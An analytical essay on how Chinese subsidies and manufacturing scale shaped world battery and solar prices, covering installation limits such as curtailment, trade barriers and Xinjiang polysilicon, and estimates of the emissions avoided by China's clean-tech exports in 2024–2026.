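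Chinese subsidies in these years therefore made batteries cheaper mainly for Chinese buyers. The benefits abroad probably grew later. Almost none of the electric models sold outside China had Chinese batteries in 2016, but 11 per cent did in 2020, and Chinese exports have grown a great deal since.

The study also counts only the central government's payments to car buyers, which are just part of China's support. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Electric Vehicle and Battery Industries?* (2024) puts total subsidies to the Chinese electric vehicle sector at more than $230 billion between 2009 and 2023, about ten times the study's figure over a period twice as long.

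There is a reasonable economic argument for such subsidies. In the model, CATL receives only 22 per cent of the benefit of its added experience, and carmakers and their customers get the rest. A company that keeps so little of the benefit will expand less than is best for everyone.

### The rule on domestic batteries

From January 2016 to June 2019, electric cars sold in China qualified for a subsidy only if their batteries came from approved manufacturers, all of which were Chinese. The share of electric models sold there that used Chinese batteries rose from under 70 per cent to nearly 90 per cent.

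At first, the rule made batteries more expensive because it forced some Chinese carmakers to switch from foreign suppliers to more expensive domestic ones. In 2014, the part of battery costs that depends on experience was about $750 per kilowatt-hour for CATL and BYD, $650 for the leading Korean suppliers and $550 for the Japanese. But the rule also concentrated orders on CATL and BYD. Experience mainly helps the company that gains it, so their costs fell quickly, and they caught up with the Koreans by 2018 and the Japanese by 2020. Trade data support this pattern, since by 2020 China's battery exports were cheaper than those of any other major exporter.

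Barwick and colleagues estimated who gained and lost by running their model with and without the rule:

- Chinese battery makers sold 24 per cent more between 2016 and 2020, and earned an extra $3.2 billion in profit.
- Chinese car buyers lost $0.8 billion through higher prices.
- Chinese carmakers lost money in 2016 and 2017, then gained from cheaper batteries. Over the whole period they came out slightly ahead.
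- Battery makers outside China sold 14 per cent less. They learned more slowly as a result, which made electric cars more expensive in Europe and the United States.

The total loss to Europe, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada was $5.9 billion in the January 2025 version, and SCCEI gives a revised figure of $7.6 billion. Both figures are larger than the gain to Chinese battery makers, so the rule probably left the world worse off overall in those years. The rule helped China to dominate the industry, but it also slowed the adoption of electric cars abroad and so did some harm to decarbonisation there, at least until cheaper Chinese batteries reached other countries.

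The rule worked for China because it came early. A company that has made one gigawatt-hour of batteries can double its total output by making one more, while a company that has made 64 must make another 64. In 2016 Chinese firms had made few enough batteries that their costs could still fall quickly as they produced more.

To test how much timing mattered, the researchers moved the rule to 2021–24 in their model. By then, foreign suppliers would have had a larger lead in experience, and batteries would already have cost less than $200 per kilowatt-hour, leaving less to gain from learning. Chinese battery makers would still have benefited, but only about a tenth as much, and the losses to Chinese buyers and carmakers would have outweighed their gain. This result depends on the assumption that market structure and subsidy rates would have stayed as they were in 2020, but it suggests that countries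 favouring domestic batteries now cannot expect the same results as China. The researchers expect the short-run effects of America's local content rules to resemble those of the delayed Chinese policy.

### Why prices rose in 2026

BloombergNEF has surveyed pack prices since 2010, when the average was $1,474 per kilowatt-hour, as McKerracher, in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, recounts. The average reached $139 in 2023, $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). It then rose to $117 in the survey of 1 December 2026, only the second annual increase on record, after one in 2022. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, gives these details:

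| Average pack price, 2026 | Dollars per kilowatt-hour | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 117 | +5% |
| China | 88 | +2% |
| Europe | 130 | −4% |
| North America | 145 | +16% |
| Electric vehicles | 104 | +2% |
| Stationary storage | 89 | +23% |

Lithium-ion battery pack prices rose about 5 per cent in 2026, from $111 to $117 per kilowatt-hour, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). The 2025 price was first reported as $108, but BloombergNEF adjusts earlier prices for inflation in each new survey, so comparing $117 with $108 would overstate the rise at 8 per cent. On the adjusted basis, the 2024 price was about $121. The increase therefore reversed only part of the previous year's fall, and packs still cost 92 per cent less than in 2010.

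The causes of the price changes differed by region and do not suggest that manufacturing became less efficient. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026) reports that demand for stationary storage was higher than expected, especially in China, and that some LFP cells became scarce while raw materials grew more expensive. Tariffs and a shift to local production raised prices in North America. China introduced a tax on batteries and reduced export tax refunds. In Europe, prices fell because buyers had better access to cheap Chinese batteries.

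Any of these can outweigh the cost reduction from a year of learning. If cumulative production grows by a third in a year, a learning rate of 9.2 per cent lowers costs by only about 4 per cent. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply, told Kothari that supply, demand and policy can affect prices in the near term but typically do not change the trend over five or ten years. BloombergNEF expects the average price to fall again in 2027.

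The forecast is plausible, though its timing is less certain. Stoikou said prices had peaked in early 2026 and were now falling. Yet CATL, EVE Energy and other Chinese manufacturers were still raising storage cell prices in September (Xiao, 2026, *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes*). The price of lithium carbonate, an important raw material, has since fallen well below its earlier peak. An executive at Envision, a Chinese maker of storage systems, estimates that this alone could cut system costs by more than 15 per cent.

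The price rise suggests that future falls may be smaller. Prices in 2025 reflected overcapacity as well as low costs, as solar prices did in 2024, so some of the increase may be a recovery in profit margins. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall more gradually from now on. Extrapolating from the average fall of 16 per cent a year between 2010 and 2025 would probably underestimate future battery prices.

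### Is the evidence stronger for batteries or for solar?

The battery study gives better evidence of how Chinese policy lowered manufacturers' costs. It uses policy changes to separate the effect of experience from other progress, and it includes the Japanese and Korean firms that competed with CATL and BYD. The solar study by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues relies on a model to link local production to prices, and that model leaves out foreign manufacturers.

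Demand for Chinese batteries is also easier to trace to Chinese policy than demand for Chinese solar panels. China's solar industry first grew on demand subsidised by foreign governments, whereas its battery makers grew by supplying Chinese carmakers, whose customers received Chinese subsidies. China has been the largest market for electric cars since 2015.

But the battery study gives less support to the claim that equipment would have been much more expensive without China. Panasonic, LG and Samsung had lower costs than their Chinese rivals in 2014 and could have supplied more of the market. The low learning rate also weakens the claim. At a rate of 9.2 per cent, if the world's battery makers had produced half as much in total, the costs that depend on experience would have been about 10 per cent higher, compared with 25 per cent for solar panels at a learning rate of 20 per cent.

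China has probably made a larger difference to world battery prices since 2020, through LFP and much greater scale, but no study of similar quality covers those years. Regional prices for 2026 give only a rough idea of its effect. An average pack costs 65 per cent more in North America than in China, but transport and tariffs account for part of that gap. The gap could understate China's contribution, because American factories depend on Chinese materials, or overstate it, because Korean and Japanese companies would have built larger factories without Chinese competition.

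## How cheap equipment becomes installed capacity, and what limits it

Cheaper equipment leads to more installed capacity. This effect was strongest when modules were the largest cost of a solar farm. It has weakened as modules have become cheap, because land, labour, grid connections and financing now make up more of the total cost. Owners also earn less from each panel when millions of others generate at the same time.

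### From module price to project cost

The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2023* puts the average cost of a large solar farm completed that year at $758 per kilowatt. Mainstream modules sold in Europe cost $261 per kilowatt. At that price, modules made up about a third of the total, so halving their price would have cut the project's cost by about 17 per cent.

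This share is approximate because it compares a European module price with a worldwide project cost, but the figures for 2025 are similar. Dardour and colleagues found that modules and inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current, averaged 35 per cent of project costs in the countries they compared. The rest went on items such as frames, cables, installation, permits and the developer's margin, and Chinese factories do little to make most of these cheaper.

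Cheaper modules used to contribute more to the fall in project costs. The average project cost $5,310 per kilowatt in 2010, in 2023 dollars. Cheaper modules account for 56 per cent of the fall in that cost between 2010 and 2016, but only 32 per cent between 2016 and 2023.

When China lowers module prices, the cost of a solar project therefore falls by a smaller percentage. In the model by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, solar equipment would have cost 50 per cent more without local Chinese subsidies. If that increase had applied to modules in 2023, a solar farm would have cost about $130 per kilowatt more, or 17 per cent.

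Interest rates can affect the cost of solar power more than module prices do, because nearly all the cost comes at the start. Suppose a solar farm costs $667 per kilowatt to build, the world average in 2025, and $12 per kilowatt a year to run. It produces 16.5 per cent of what it would at constant full output, and its owner repays the capital over 25 years. At 5 per cent interest, its electricity costs 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Halving the module price would lower that to about 3.6 cents, but an interest rate of 10 per cent would raise it to 5.9 cents. Lenders usually charge more in poorer countries, so electricity from equally cheap panels can cost more there.

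Other costs can cancel out the savings from cheaper modules. In Germany, the cost of a large solar farm rose by 40 per cent in 2025 even though module prices fell. In China, the cost of building one fell by 12 per cent, but the cost of the electricity it would produce rose by 7 per cent. Dardour and colleagues attribute this to higher financing costs after China stopped guaranteeing prices to new projects. The expected output of new Chinese solar farms was also lower than a year earlier.

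### The falling value of midday power

In most wholesale electricity markets, the most expensive power station needed in a given hour sets the price for all of them. The first solar farms on a grid displace stations that burn costly fuel, so their output is valuable. As more are built, they compete with one another, and the midday price falls towards zero. It can become negative when owners pay customers to take electricity from power stations that are expensive to switch off.

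This happens while solar still provides a modest share of the year's electricity. In a hypothetical country that always uses 10 GW and has no storage or links to its neighbours, any panels beyond the first 10 GW would add nothing useful at noon on a sunny day. Yet with the yield assumed above, those first 10 GW would supply only about a sixth of the country's electricity over the year. *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that 35 countries now have enough panels to meet more than 10 per cent of their electricity demand, up from 18 in 2023.

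Batteries restore some of the lost value by moving electricity from noon to the evening. *Solar plus batteries ‘cheaper than new coal’ for meeting China’s rising demand* (Carbon Brief, 2024) summarises Lin and Kahrl's study comparing this approach with building new coal plants in China. They calculated the "net capacity cost" of five ways to meet demand growth in a hypothetical province, where peak demand rises by 1.5 GW and annual consumption by 6,570 GWh. Net capacity cost is the yearly fixed cost of the new plants minus what they earn in the electricity market, for each kilowatt of extra peak demand, so a negative figure means a profit.

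| How the province meets the growth | Net cost, yuan per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|
| New coal plants only | 471 |
| Solar for 70% of the energy, coal for the rest | 83 |
| Solar for all the energy, coal plants as backup | −83 |
| Solar, with batteries that keep the grid's frequency steady | −181 |
| Solar, with batteries that store cheap power for expensive hours | 115 |

Lin and Kahrl allowed for the possibility that the sun may not shine when demand peaks. In the last three cases, the province needs roughly 3.75 GW of panels, but they count for only 0.75 GW towards meeting peak demand. Coal plants or batteries must supply the other 0.75 GW needed at the peak.

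The cheapest option has limited scope because a few large batteries can provide all the frequency control a grid needs. The last row, solar with batteries, is a better guide to what batteries can do on a large scale. This option is still far cheaper than coal alone, but mainly because Lin and Kahrl expected solar farms to earn 319 yuan more than their fixed costs. If low midday prices eliminated that profit, solar with batteries would cost 434 yuan, only slightly less than coal.

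Batteries have become much cheaper since then. Lin and Kahrl put the price at about 1 yuan per watt-hour in 2024, already more than 30 per cent below the price in their calculation. Dardour and colleagues put the installed cost in China in 2025 at less than $70 per kilowatt-hour, or about half a yuan per watt-hour. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) reports that in very sunny regions, electricity from solar farms with enough batteries to supply power around the clock costs $54–82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $70–85 from new coal plants in China. The advantage is less certain in cloudier places, including much of eastern China, where most of the country's people live.

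Cheap batteries also need frequent use to recover their cost quickly. Suppose a battery in China costs $70 per kilowatt-hour of storage, its operator buys power at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and sells it at 7 cents, and 15 per cent of the power is lost in storage. Each full cycle then earns about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour of storage. Before interest and running costs, the battery pays for itself in four years at 350 cycles a year, but takes seven years at 200. According to a BloombergNEF analyst quoted by 陆, batteries in the best Chinese regions complete about 350 cycles a year, but those in most regions only 150 to 250.

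### Pakistan and Africa

Pakistan is the clearest example of solar growth driven by cheap imports. It imported about 17 GW of Chinese panels in 2024, roughly double the 2023 figure, according to Ember, an energy think tank. The power stations on its national grid have a combined capacity of about 46 GW. Households, farms and factories bought most of the panels because grid electricity had become expensive and power cuts were common. Some could also sell surplus power to the grid on generous terms.

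The price of the panels mattered a great deal in a country short of foreign currency. 17 GW of panels cost about $1.7 billion at around 10 cents per watt. They would have cost about $6.5 billion at 38 cents, the minimum price the United States now sets for imports. At an average yield, the panels could produce about 25,000 GWh a year, close to a fifth of what the national grid supplies.

The boom created a problem for Pakistan's electricity companies, which must make fixed payments to many power stations whether or not they need the electricity. If customers who buy a fifth of the electricity switch to their own panels, the companies must recover the same fixed costs from the remaining four-fifths, so the charge per unit for those costs rises by 25 per cent. That gives more customers a reason to install panels, while people who cannot afford them pay more. Most solar owners still rely on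 the grid after dark. In response, the government has moved to cut what it pays solar owners for surplus power.

Pakistan's experience suggests that cheap modules can spread quickly without a large state programme if grid electricity is expensive enough. Other countries may follow. pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that IEA head Fatih Birol expected surges in Saudi Arabia and several South-East Asian countries as well as Pakistan.

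African imports of Chinese panels are growing from a lower base. Ember counted about 15 GW shipped to the continent in the year to June 2025, 60 per cent more than in the previous year, with records in 20 countries. Dardour and colleagues estimate that the average cost of large solar farms in Africa fell from $3,520 per kilowatt in 2015 to $837 in 2025.

Some imported equipment may sit in warehouses or be exported again, so import figures don't measure installed capacity. Bhambhani (2026), in *China’s Solar Module Exports Rebound 45% In September 2026*, reports that Africa bought 1.56 GW of Chinese modules that month and 5.44 GW of solar cells not yet assembled into modules. Kenya bought 3.45 GW of the cells, the largest amount China had ever shipped to one country in a month. Analysts at InfoLink, a market research firm, think Kenyan factories will turn most of them into modules for export,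 mainly to the United States. Counting those cells as African solar power would greatly overstate its growth.

### Orders during the Hormuz crisis

In early 2026, conflict between Iran and the United States closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. Fuel prices jumped, and countries that relied on imported fuel had a new reason to buy solar panels and batteries. *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that China's exports of solar equipment, batteries and electric vehicles reached $55 billion in the first quarter, 56 per cent more than a year earlier.

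Some of that increase was unrelated to the crisis, because customers were hurrying to buy before China ended a tax refund on solar exports and reduced the one on batteries. April is a better test because the changes had taken effect by then. The value of exports was still 38 per cent higher than a year earlier, and *Why China's solar boom is slowing down* (Patel, 2026) describes strong demand in Europe, Asia and Africa.

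The surge in solar module shipments did not last. They were fairly weak from May to August and totalled 181 GW from January to September, down 12 per cent from the same months of 2025. Exports of unassembled cells rose, but combined exports of modules and cells still fell by about 6 per cent. September was stronger, partly because the Middle East received deliveries that shipping problems had delayed.

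The crisis therefore seems to have brought some solar orders forward rather than increasing the year's total. It may have had a more lasting effect on batteries and electric cars, which count towards the export values but not the module figures. Module exports might have fallen further without the crisis, since tariffs were rising and European demand was weak.

### Curtailment and China's slowdown

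The world will probably install fewer solar panels in 2026 than in 2025, for the first time in about two decades. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's latest forecast:

| Solar capacity installed, GW | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 383 | 243 | −37% |
| Rest of the world | 272 | 313 | +15% |
| World | 655 | 556 | −15% |

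(China's official total for 2025 is 315 GW. It is lower largely because officials measure much of the capacity after the inverter, while BloombergNEF counts the peak output of the panels.)

BloombergNEF had expected the world to install 649 GW of solar. Jenny Chase and her colleagues there call 2026 "the year when the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic", after nearly two decades in which most analysts underestimated solar growth.

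The decline in China began with a change in how solar farms earn money. Projects connected before June 2025 could receive a fixed price for their power. Newer ones compete for contracts that guarantee a lower price for a limited amount of electricity, and must sell the rest on the market. Developers rushed to finish projects before the deadline, and installations fell from 93 GW in May 2025 to 14 GW in June.

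That rush makes the 2026 figures look worse than they are. China installed 86 GW in the first seven months of 2026, 61 per cent less than a year earlier, but its July total was up 28 per cent (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *China adds 14.1GW solar PV in July as renewables installations rebound*). David Fishman, an energy consultant quoted by Patel, thinks falling demand is too simple an explanation for the decline, because developers and banks are still learning to finance projects without guaranteed revenue. If he is right, installation should recover as they adapt.

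BloombergNEF gives more weight to saturation, with too much solar power at noon and too little use for it. The evidence on curtailment supports this view, at least for now. Myllyvirta calculates that if wind and solar farms had been as productive as a year earlier, new ones would have added 160,000 GWh of generation in China in the first quarter of 2026, more than the 120,000 GWh growth in electricity demand. Generation from all clean sources rose by only 60,000 GWh. Solar capacity grew by 33 per cent, but solar output grew by 18 per cent.

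Weather explains about a quarter of the drop in output per unit of solar capacity and half of the drop for wind. Myllyvirta attributes the rest to curtailment, much of it missing from official statistics, which leave out power lost for reasons such as market trading. This estimate is indirect, because anything else that lowered output, such as faulty equipment, would also count as curtailment. However, the explanation fits well with the location and timing of the decline, which was largest in northern provinces during the heating season, when plants that supply both heat and electricity cannot easily reduce their output.

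China could use more of the solar power it now curtails without building new transmission lines. Many coal plants have contracts to supply fixed amounts of electricity at fixed prices, so their owners gain nothing by cutting output when the sun shines. Provinces also agree most of their electricity trades a year ahead. Modelling of the 2023 grid suggests that flexible operation would have almost eliminated curtailment, although China has added a great deal of solar capacity since then. If the government changes these rules, existing panels will deliver more electricity. Until then, curtailment lowers the return on new panels.

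Grid limits are spreading beyond China. *Snapshot 2026 FS* (2026), from the IEA's solar research programme, IEA PVPS, finds that the main obstacle to installation is shifting from the cost of modules to connecting them and using their output. Despite the slowdown, the IEA has cut its forecast for China's growth in renewable capacity between 2026 and 2030 by only about 5 per cent.

### Trade barriers

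The United States has the highest import barriers of the large markets. On 4 December 2026, it introduced a minimum import price of $0.38 per watt for modules and $0.22 for cells, plus a 15 per cent tariff. American module prices had already risen by 35 per cent between July and October, to a median of $0.385 per watt, while a common type of module in Europe averaged €0.114 (about $0.13). The gap of roughly $0.25 per watt adds about $250 per kilowatt to the cost of an American solar farm. The average American project in 2025 cost about five times that amount per kilowatt, already more than twice the Chinese average.

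Kenya's cell imports suggest that in 2026 manufacturers were still trying to avoid American tariffs by finishing modules in other countries. A minimum price could make that less worthwhile, because exporters could not use low costs to undercut American factories.

Europe remains China's largest regional market. The European Union let its duties on Chinese panels lapse and has since adopted milder rules. These require governments to consider factors other than price, such as security of supply, when they award some support for renewable energy.

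India has gone further, with import duties on cells and modules and a list of approved manufacturers that most projects must use. Even so, a large Indian solar farm cost $545 per kilowatt in 2025, barely more than a Chinese one. Solar power can stay cheap despite such barriers, especially where labour and construction are cheap. But Indian factories have benefited from Chinese machinery and materials, so India's low costs are not evidence of what would have happened without China.

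### Dependence on one supplier

Relying on China for solar panels is less dangerous than relying on the Gulf for gas, because a halt in panel deliveries would disrupt only new construction. Existing panels would keep working for decades, whereas gas power stations would run out of fuel within weeks or months if their deliveries stopped.

A long interruption in Chinese supply could still delay decarbonisation by years, because few factories outside China make wafers or battery anodes in large quantities. China has shown it is willing to use this position. In October 2025 it announced export controls on some advanced batteries and anode materials, then suspended them the next month as part of a trade truce with the United States. Countries that pay more for local factories therefore gain some protection against an interruption, but they slow installation if the extra cost is high.

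Dependence on China has also tied solar power to human rights abuses in Xinjiang, a north-western region that made about 45 per cent of the world's solar-grade polysilicon in 2020. In 2021, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University linked the region's polysilicon manufacturers to state programmes that place Uyghurs and other minorities in jobs they may be unable to refuse. In 2022, the UN human rights office reported signs of coercion in such programmes. China denies using forced labour. Since June 2022, the United States has barred goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang unless the importer can prove they were made without forced labour.

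Xinjiang's share of polysilicon production has since fallen, but buyers still find it hard to trace the material through several stages of manufacturing. From December 2027, the European Union will ban products made with forced labour.

Solar power would remain affordable without polysilicon from Xinjiang. A module needs roughly 2 grams of polysilicon per watt. If polysilicon cost $21 a kilogram, the new American minimum import price, instead of the average 2025 market price of $4.87, a module would cost about 3 cents more per watt. That would add around 5 per cent to the cost of an average solar farm. Purifying silicon takes a lot of electricity, so cheap coal power in Xinjiang probably did more than low wages to reduce the price of its polysilicon. Low panel prices therefore don't depend on forced labour, even if some manufacturers profited from it.

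### Can prices below cost last?

If China's capacity to make modules stays at about 1,200 GW a year and world installation falls to 556 GW, more than half of that capacity will be unnecessary. Slav (2026) reports in *China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount* that Jinko Solar, JA Solar and Tongwei, three of the largest manufacturers, made bigger losses in the first half of 2026. JA Solar said that efforts to reduce capacity had not yet taken full effect.

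The Chinese government now wants to end the solar price war. According to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026), regulators are tightening limits on factories' energy use, which should push out inefficient producers. They are also introducing a standard method for calculating production costs, since without one a company accused of selling below cost can dispute what its costs are.

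The government has also made exports more expensive. In April 2026 it ended the 9 per cent value-added tax refund on exported solar modules. If manufacturers pass on the full amount, a solar farm abroad will cost about 3 per cent more. For batteries, the government cut the refund from 9 to 6 per cent in April and will end it in January 2027. It also began charging a 2 per cent consumption tax on batteries in September 2026 and will double it a year later.

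The effect on solar prices has been mixed so far. In Europe, module prices rose by 5 to 14 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, depending on the type of module. In June, The Star's *Solar policy shift set to shake up industry* (2026) described the sector as entering a period of stable prices. But by September, some European distributors were selling modules for close to €0.08 per watt to clear unsold stock.

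Prices could stay below cost for another year or two, because firms still gain by running factories they have already built, and local officials want to keep the jobs. Prices cannot stay that low indefinitely, because manufacturers must eventually replace equipment and repay loans.

Low prices also come with some less obvious risks. Factory inspections in 2025 found more serious defects in newer manufacturing centres, and a 25-year warranty is worth little if the company that issued it goes bankrupt.

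Most buyers, however, could easily absorb a return to profitable prices. On the rough assumption that the ten largest manufacturers sold 500 GW of modules between them in 2024, their losses of $4.5 billion came to about 1 cent per watt. To earn a reasonable return, they would have to raise prices by more than that, perhaps by 3 cents. This would raise the cost of an average solar farm by less than 5 per cent, and the cost of electricity from the hypothetical farm described earlier by about 4 per cent. If that farm's interest rate rose from 5 to 6 per cent, the cost of its electricity would rise by twice as much.

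## Emissions avoided abroad and emissions produced in China

Analysts cannot directly measure the emissions avoided by using solar panels and batteries, so they estimate them by comparing a world that has this equipment with one in which fossil fuels do the same job. They do not consider whether another manufacturer would have supplied the equipment.

For solar panels, the calculation is:

avoided emissions per year = capacity × 8,760 hours × share of full output × carbon intensity

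The emissions that solar panels avoid depend on the grid's carbon intensity, which is the number of grams of carbon dioxide it emits per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Panels with a capacity of 1 GW that average 17 per cent of their full output generate about 1.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. They avoid about 0.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on a grid that emits 600 grams per kilowatt-hour, but only 0.3 million tonnes on one that emits 200 grams.

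Electric cars, by contrast, avoid more emissions where the grid is cleaner, because they use electricity. Myllyvirta (2025), in *China's clean-energy exports in 2024 alone will cut overseas CO2 by 1%*, assumes that an electric car travels 15,000 kilometres a year, uses 21 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres, and replaces a car that emits 230 grams of CO2 per kilometre. In China's export markets, where electricity generation emitted an average of 395 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, charging the car emits 83 grams per kilometre, which saves about 2.2 tonnes a year. At China's own average of 580 grams per kilowatt-hour, the car saves 1.6 tonnes. The saving disappears at around 1,100 grams per kilowatt-hour, and Myllyvirta finds that electric cars currently save nothing in countries with the dirtiest grids, such as Uzbekistan and Botswana.

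### What the exports save

China's exports of solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electric vehicles in 2026 are on track to avoid about 450 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly 2 per cent of emissions outside China. *China’s clean-tech exports in 2026 to avoid as much CO2 as Brazil* (Myllyvirta, 2026) bases this estimate on customs data and information on the electricity system in each destination. The lifetime saving is 8.4 billion tonnes. The calculation assumes that solar panels and wind turbines run for 20 years, cars and batteries for ten, and electric two-wheelers for five (Jendrischik, 2026, *Chinas Cleantech-Exporte vermeiden 450 Mio. Tonnen CO2*).

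| Year of export | Avoided per year, million tonnes | Avoided over lifetime, billion tonnes | Emitted in manufacturing, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first estimate | 220 | 4.0 | 110 |
| 2024, revised | about 270 (derived) | 5.0 | – |
| 2025 | 370 | 6.8 | 170 |
| 2026, projected | 450 | 8.4 | – |

The estimate of the lifetime emissions avoided by China's 2024 exports was a quarter higher in the 2026 analysis than in the 2025 one. A change of method probably explains much of the increase. In 2025 Myllyvirta assumed that solar panels displaced each country's average electricity mix, whereas the 2026 analysis uses the power sources that panels are likely to displace. The 2026 analysis also counts electric two-wheelers, but they contribute less than 1 per cent of the total.

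Solar equipment accounts for 6.4 billion of the 6.8 billion tonnes that the 2025 exports should avoid. Cars and batteries together account for only 170 million tonnes, slightly less than wind turbines. In the 2025 analysis, Myllyvirta assumed that every exported battery would go into a passenger car, so the estimate left out the emissions avoided when batteries let a grid use more solar power. The estimate for batteries is therefore probably too low, and the gap will grow as more of them go into storage.

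Making the equipment also causes emissions, mostly before it has avoided any. The 2025 exports caused about 170 million tonnes of emissions in China and avoid 370 million tonnes a year abroad, so they take about six months to offset their manufacturing emissions. For the 2024 exports, Myllyvirta estimated this time at four months for solar panels, two years for wind turbines and three years for electric vehicles and batteries. Even if the true manufacturing emissions were twice as high, the average would be about a year, which is short for equipment that lasts 10 or 20 years.

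More than half of the exports by value went to rich countries in the first three quarters of 2026, but 76 per cent of the lifetime emissions savings were in the global south, including 52 per cent in South and South-East Asia. Panels there receive more sun and feed grids that rely more on coal. The emissions savings are largest in India, followed by the United States.

China's exported equipment avoids 450 million tonnes of emissions a year, or about 1.3 per cent of the world total, but some reports have made the savings look far larger. According to a Fortune headline, China's exports would avert 24 per cent of global emissions. The article beneath it, *'This is a pivot point for the outlook of global energy'* (Delgado, 2026), compares the 8.4 billion tonnes saved over the equipment's whole life with the world's emissions in a single year. Delgado also reports that independent experts found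 the estimate in line with the scale of China's exports but could not validate the data.

China's commerce ministry says that wind and solar exports have cut global emissions by about 4.1 billion tonnes over five years, an average of 820 million a year, according to the Reuters investigation *How China’s clean-tech machine is reshaping the global climate fight* (2026). That figure looks high unless it includes a lot of older equipment that is still running. By Myllyvirta's estimates, all the clean-energy equipment China exported in 2024 and 2025 together avoids only about 640 million tonnes a year, and most of the five years had passed before that equipment was running.

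### Are all the panels running?

China exported enough solar panels, cells and wafers in 2025 to supply 436 GW of panels. BloombergNEF estimates that the rest of the world installed only 272 GW that year. Even if all of those panels had contained Chinese cells or wafers, they would have used less than two-thirds of China's exports.

Some of the difference may be small rooftop systems that BloombergNEF missed, particularly in countries such as Pakistan. Some of the equipment was probably still in warehouses or factories at the end of the year. Delay does not seem to explain the whole gap, since BloombergNEF forecasts 313 GW outside China for 2026, also well below China's 2025 exports. If only 272 GW of the 2025 exports were running, the solar saving would be about 200 million tonnes a year instead of 320 million.

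The growth in 2026 is also uncertain. Myllyvirta reports that solar exports rose by 22 per cent in the first three quarters, but combined shipments of modules and cells, measured in gigawatts, fell by about 6 per cent. Wafer exports could explain some of the difference. Myllyvirta's full-year projection assumes that the last quarter grows as fast as the first three. Those three included March, when exports of solar equipment, batteries and electric vehicles rose by 70 per cent, partly because of a new policy on solar exports, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 30 April 2026* (2026). The 370 million tonnes for 2025 is therefore a safer figure than the 450 million for 2026, though both assume that buyers install everything.

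### Which power stations burn less?

The emissions a new solar panel avoids depend on the marginal power station, the one that reduces its output when more solar power arrives. The grid's average carbon intensity can therefore be a poor guide. Suppose a country gets half of its electricity from hydropower and half from coal plants that emit 1,000 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The average is 500 grams, but if the dams keep running and the coal plants cut back, each kilowatt-hour of solar power avoids 1,000 grams.

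Myllyvirta called the average a conservative assumption because it counts no avoided emissions from panels sent to countries with very clean electricity, such as Sweden or Ethiopia, even though those panels might prevent new fossil fuel plants as demand grows. Elsewhere, the average can overstate the emissions avoided. Suppose a country gets 70 per cent of its electricity from coal at 950 grams per kilowatt-hour and the rest from gas at 400, for an average of 785 grams. Gas is often more expensive than coal, so gas plants may cut back first, and a panel would then avoid only about half the emissions that the average implies. If the grid already has too much solar power at noon, another panel may displace only solar power from other panels and avoid no emissions in that hour.

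The newer estimate does not seem to rely on an extreme assumption. Spreading the 6.4 billion tonnes avoided by the 2025 solar exports over 20 years, and dividing by nearly 720 TWh of output a year, gives roughly 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. That is a little more than an efficient gas plant emits and about half of what a coal plant emits. The figure would be too high if most of the panels displaced gas or other solar power, and too low if they mainly displaced coal. Because so much of the equipment is going to coal-heavy grids in Asia, I expect the figure to be about right or low for now.

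### Extra electricity and cleaner grids

Solar power can also add to the supply from fossil fuel instead of replacing it. A shopkeeper in Lahore who buys panels because of power cuts may use some of their output to run an air conditioner that was previously off. This makes the shopkeeper better off but avoids no emissions. If a third of the output from the 1 GW of panels described earlier went to new uses like this, the panels would avoid 0.6 million tonnes a year instead of 0.9 million. Panels and electric cars also reduce demand for coal and oil, which makes these fuels cheaper, so someone else may burn more of them.

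Solar panels can avoid emissions even when a country's total emissions do not fall. If electricity demand grows by 50 TWh and solar power supplies all of it, emissions stay flat, but they would have risen if coal plants had supplied the growth. India, where the exports avoid the most emissions, seems to fit this pattern. Myllyvirta and Aggarwal attribute the pause in India's emissions growth to clean energy in *India’s power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge*. This is better evidence of displacement than import figures, though slow growth in demand can also keep emissions flat.

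Each panel should avoid fewer emissions per year as grids become cleaner. Dividing the 8.4 billion tonnes by 450 million a year gives nearly 19 years, close to the working life of a panel, so the lifetime estimate apparently includes little or no decline. A panel's lifetime saving would be 25% smaller if the carbon intensity of the displaced power fell steadily by half over 20 years, and 50% smaller if it fell steadily to zero. Panels that last 25 or 30 years would make up some of the difference, and exported electric cars would save more each year as the grids that charge them became cleaner.

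However, counting the emissions avoided by each panel separately can understate what the panels achieve together. On a grid that has replaced all its coal plants with solar power and batteries, removing one panel would hardly change emissions, but removing all of them would bring back coal. Each new shipment therefore looks less useful, partly because earlier shipments have already replaced coal.

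### Would someone else have sold the panels?

Myllyvirta finds that most Chinese exports went to new or expanded markets, so other manufacturers could maintain their sales. This suggests that Chinese firms did more than take customers from rivals, but it doesn't show how much those rivals would have sold without Chinese competition. German, Korean or Indian factories might have grown along with the market.

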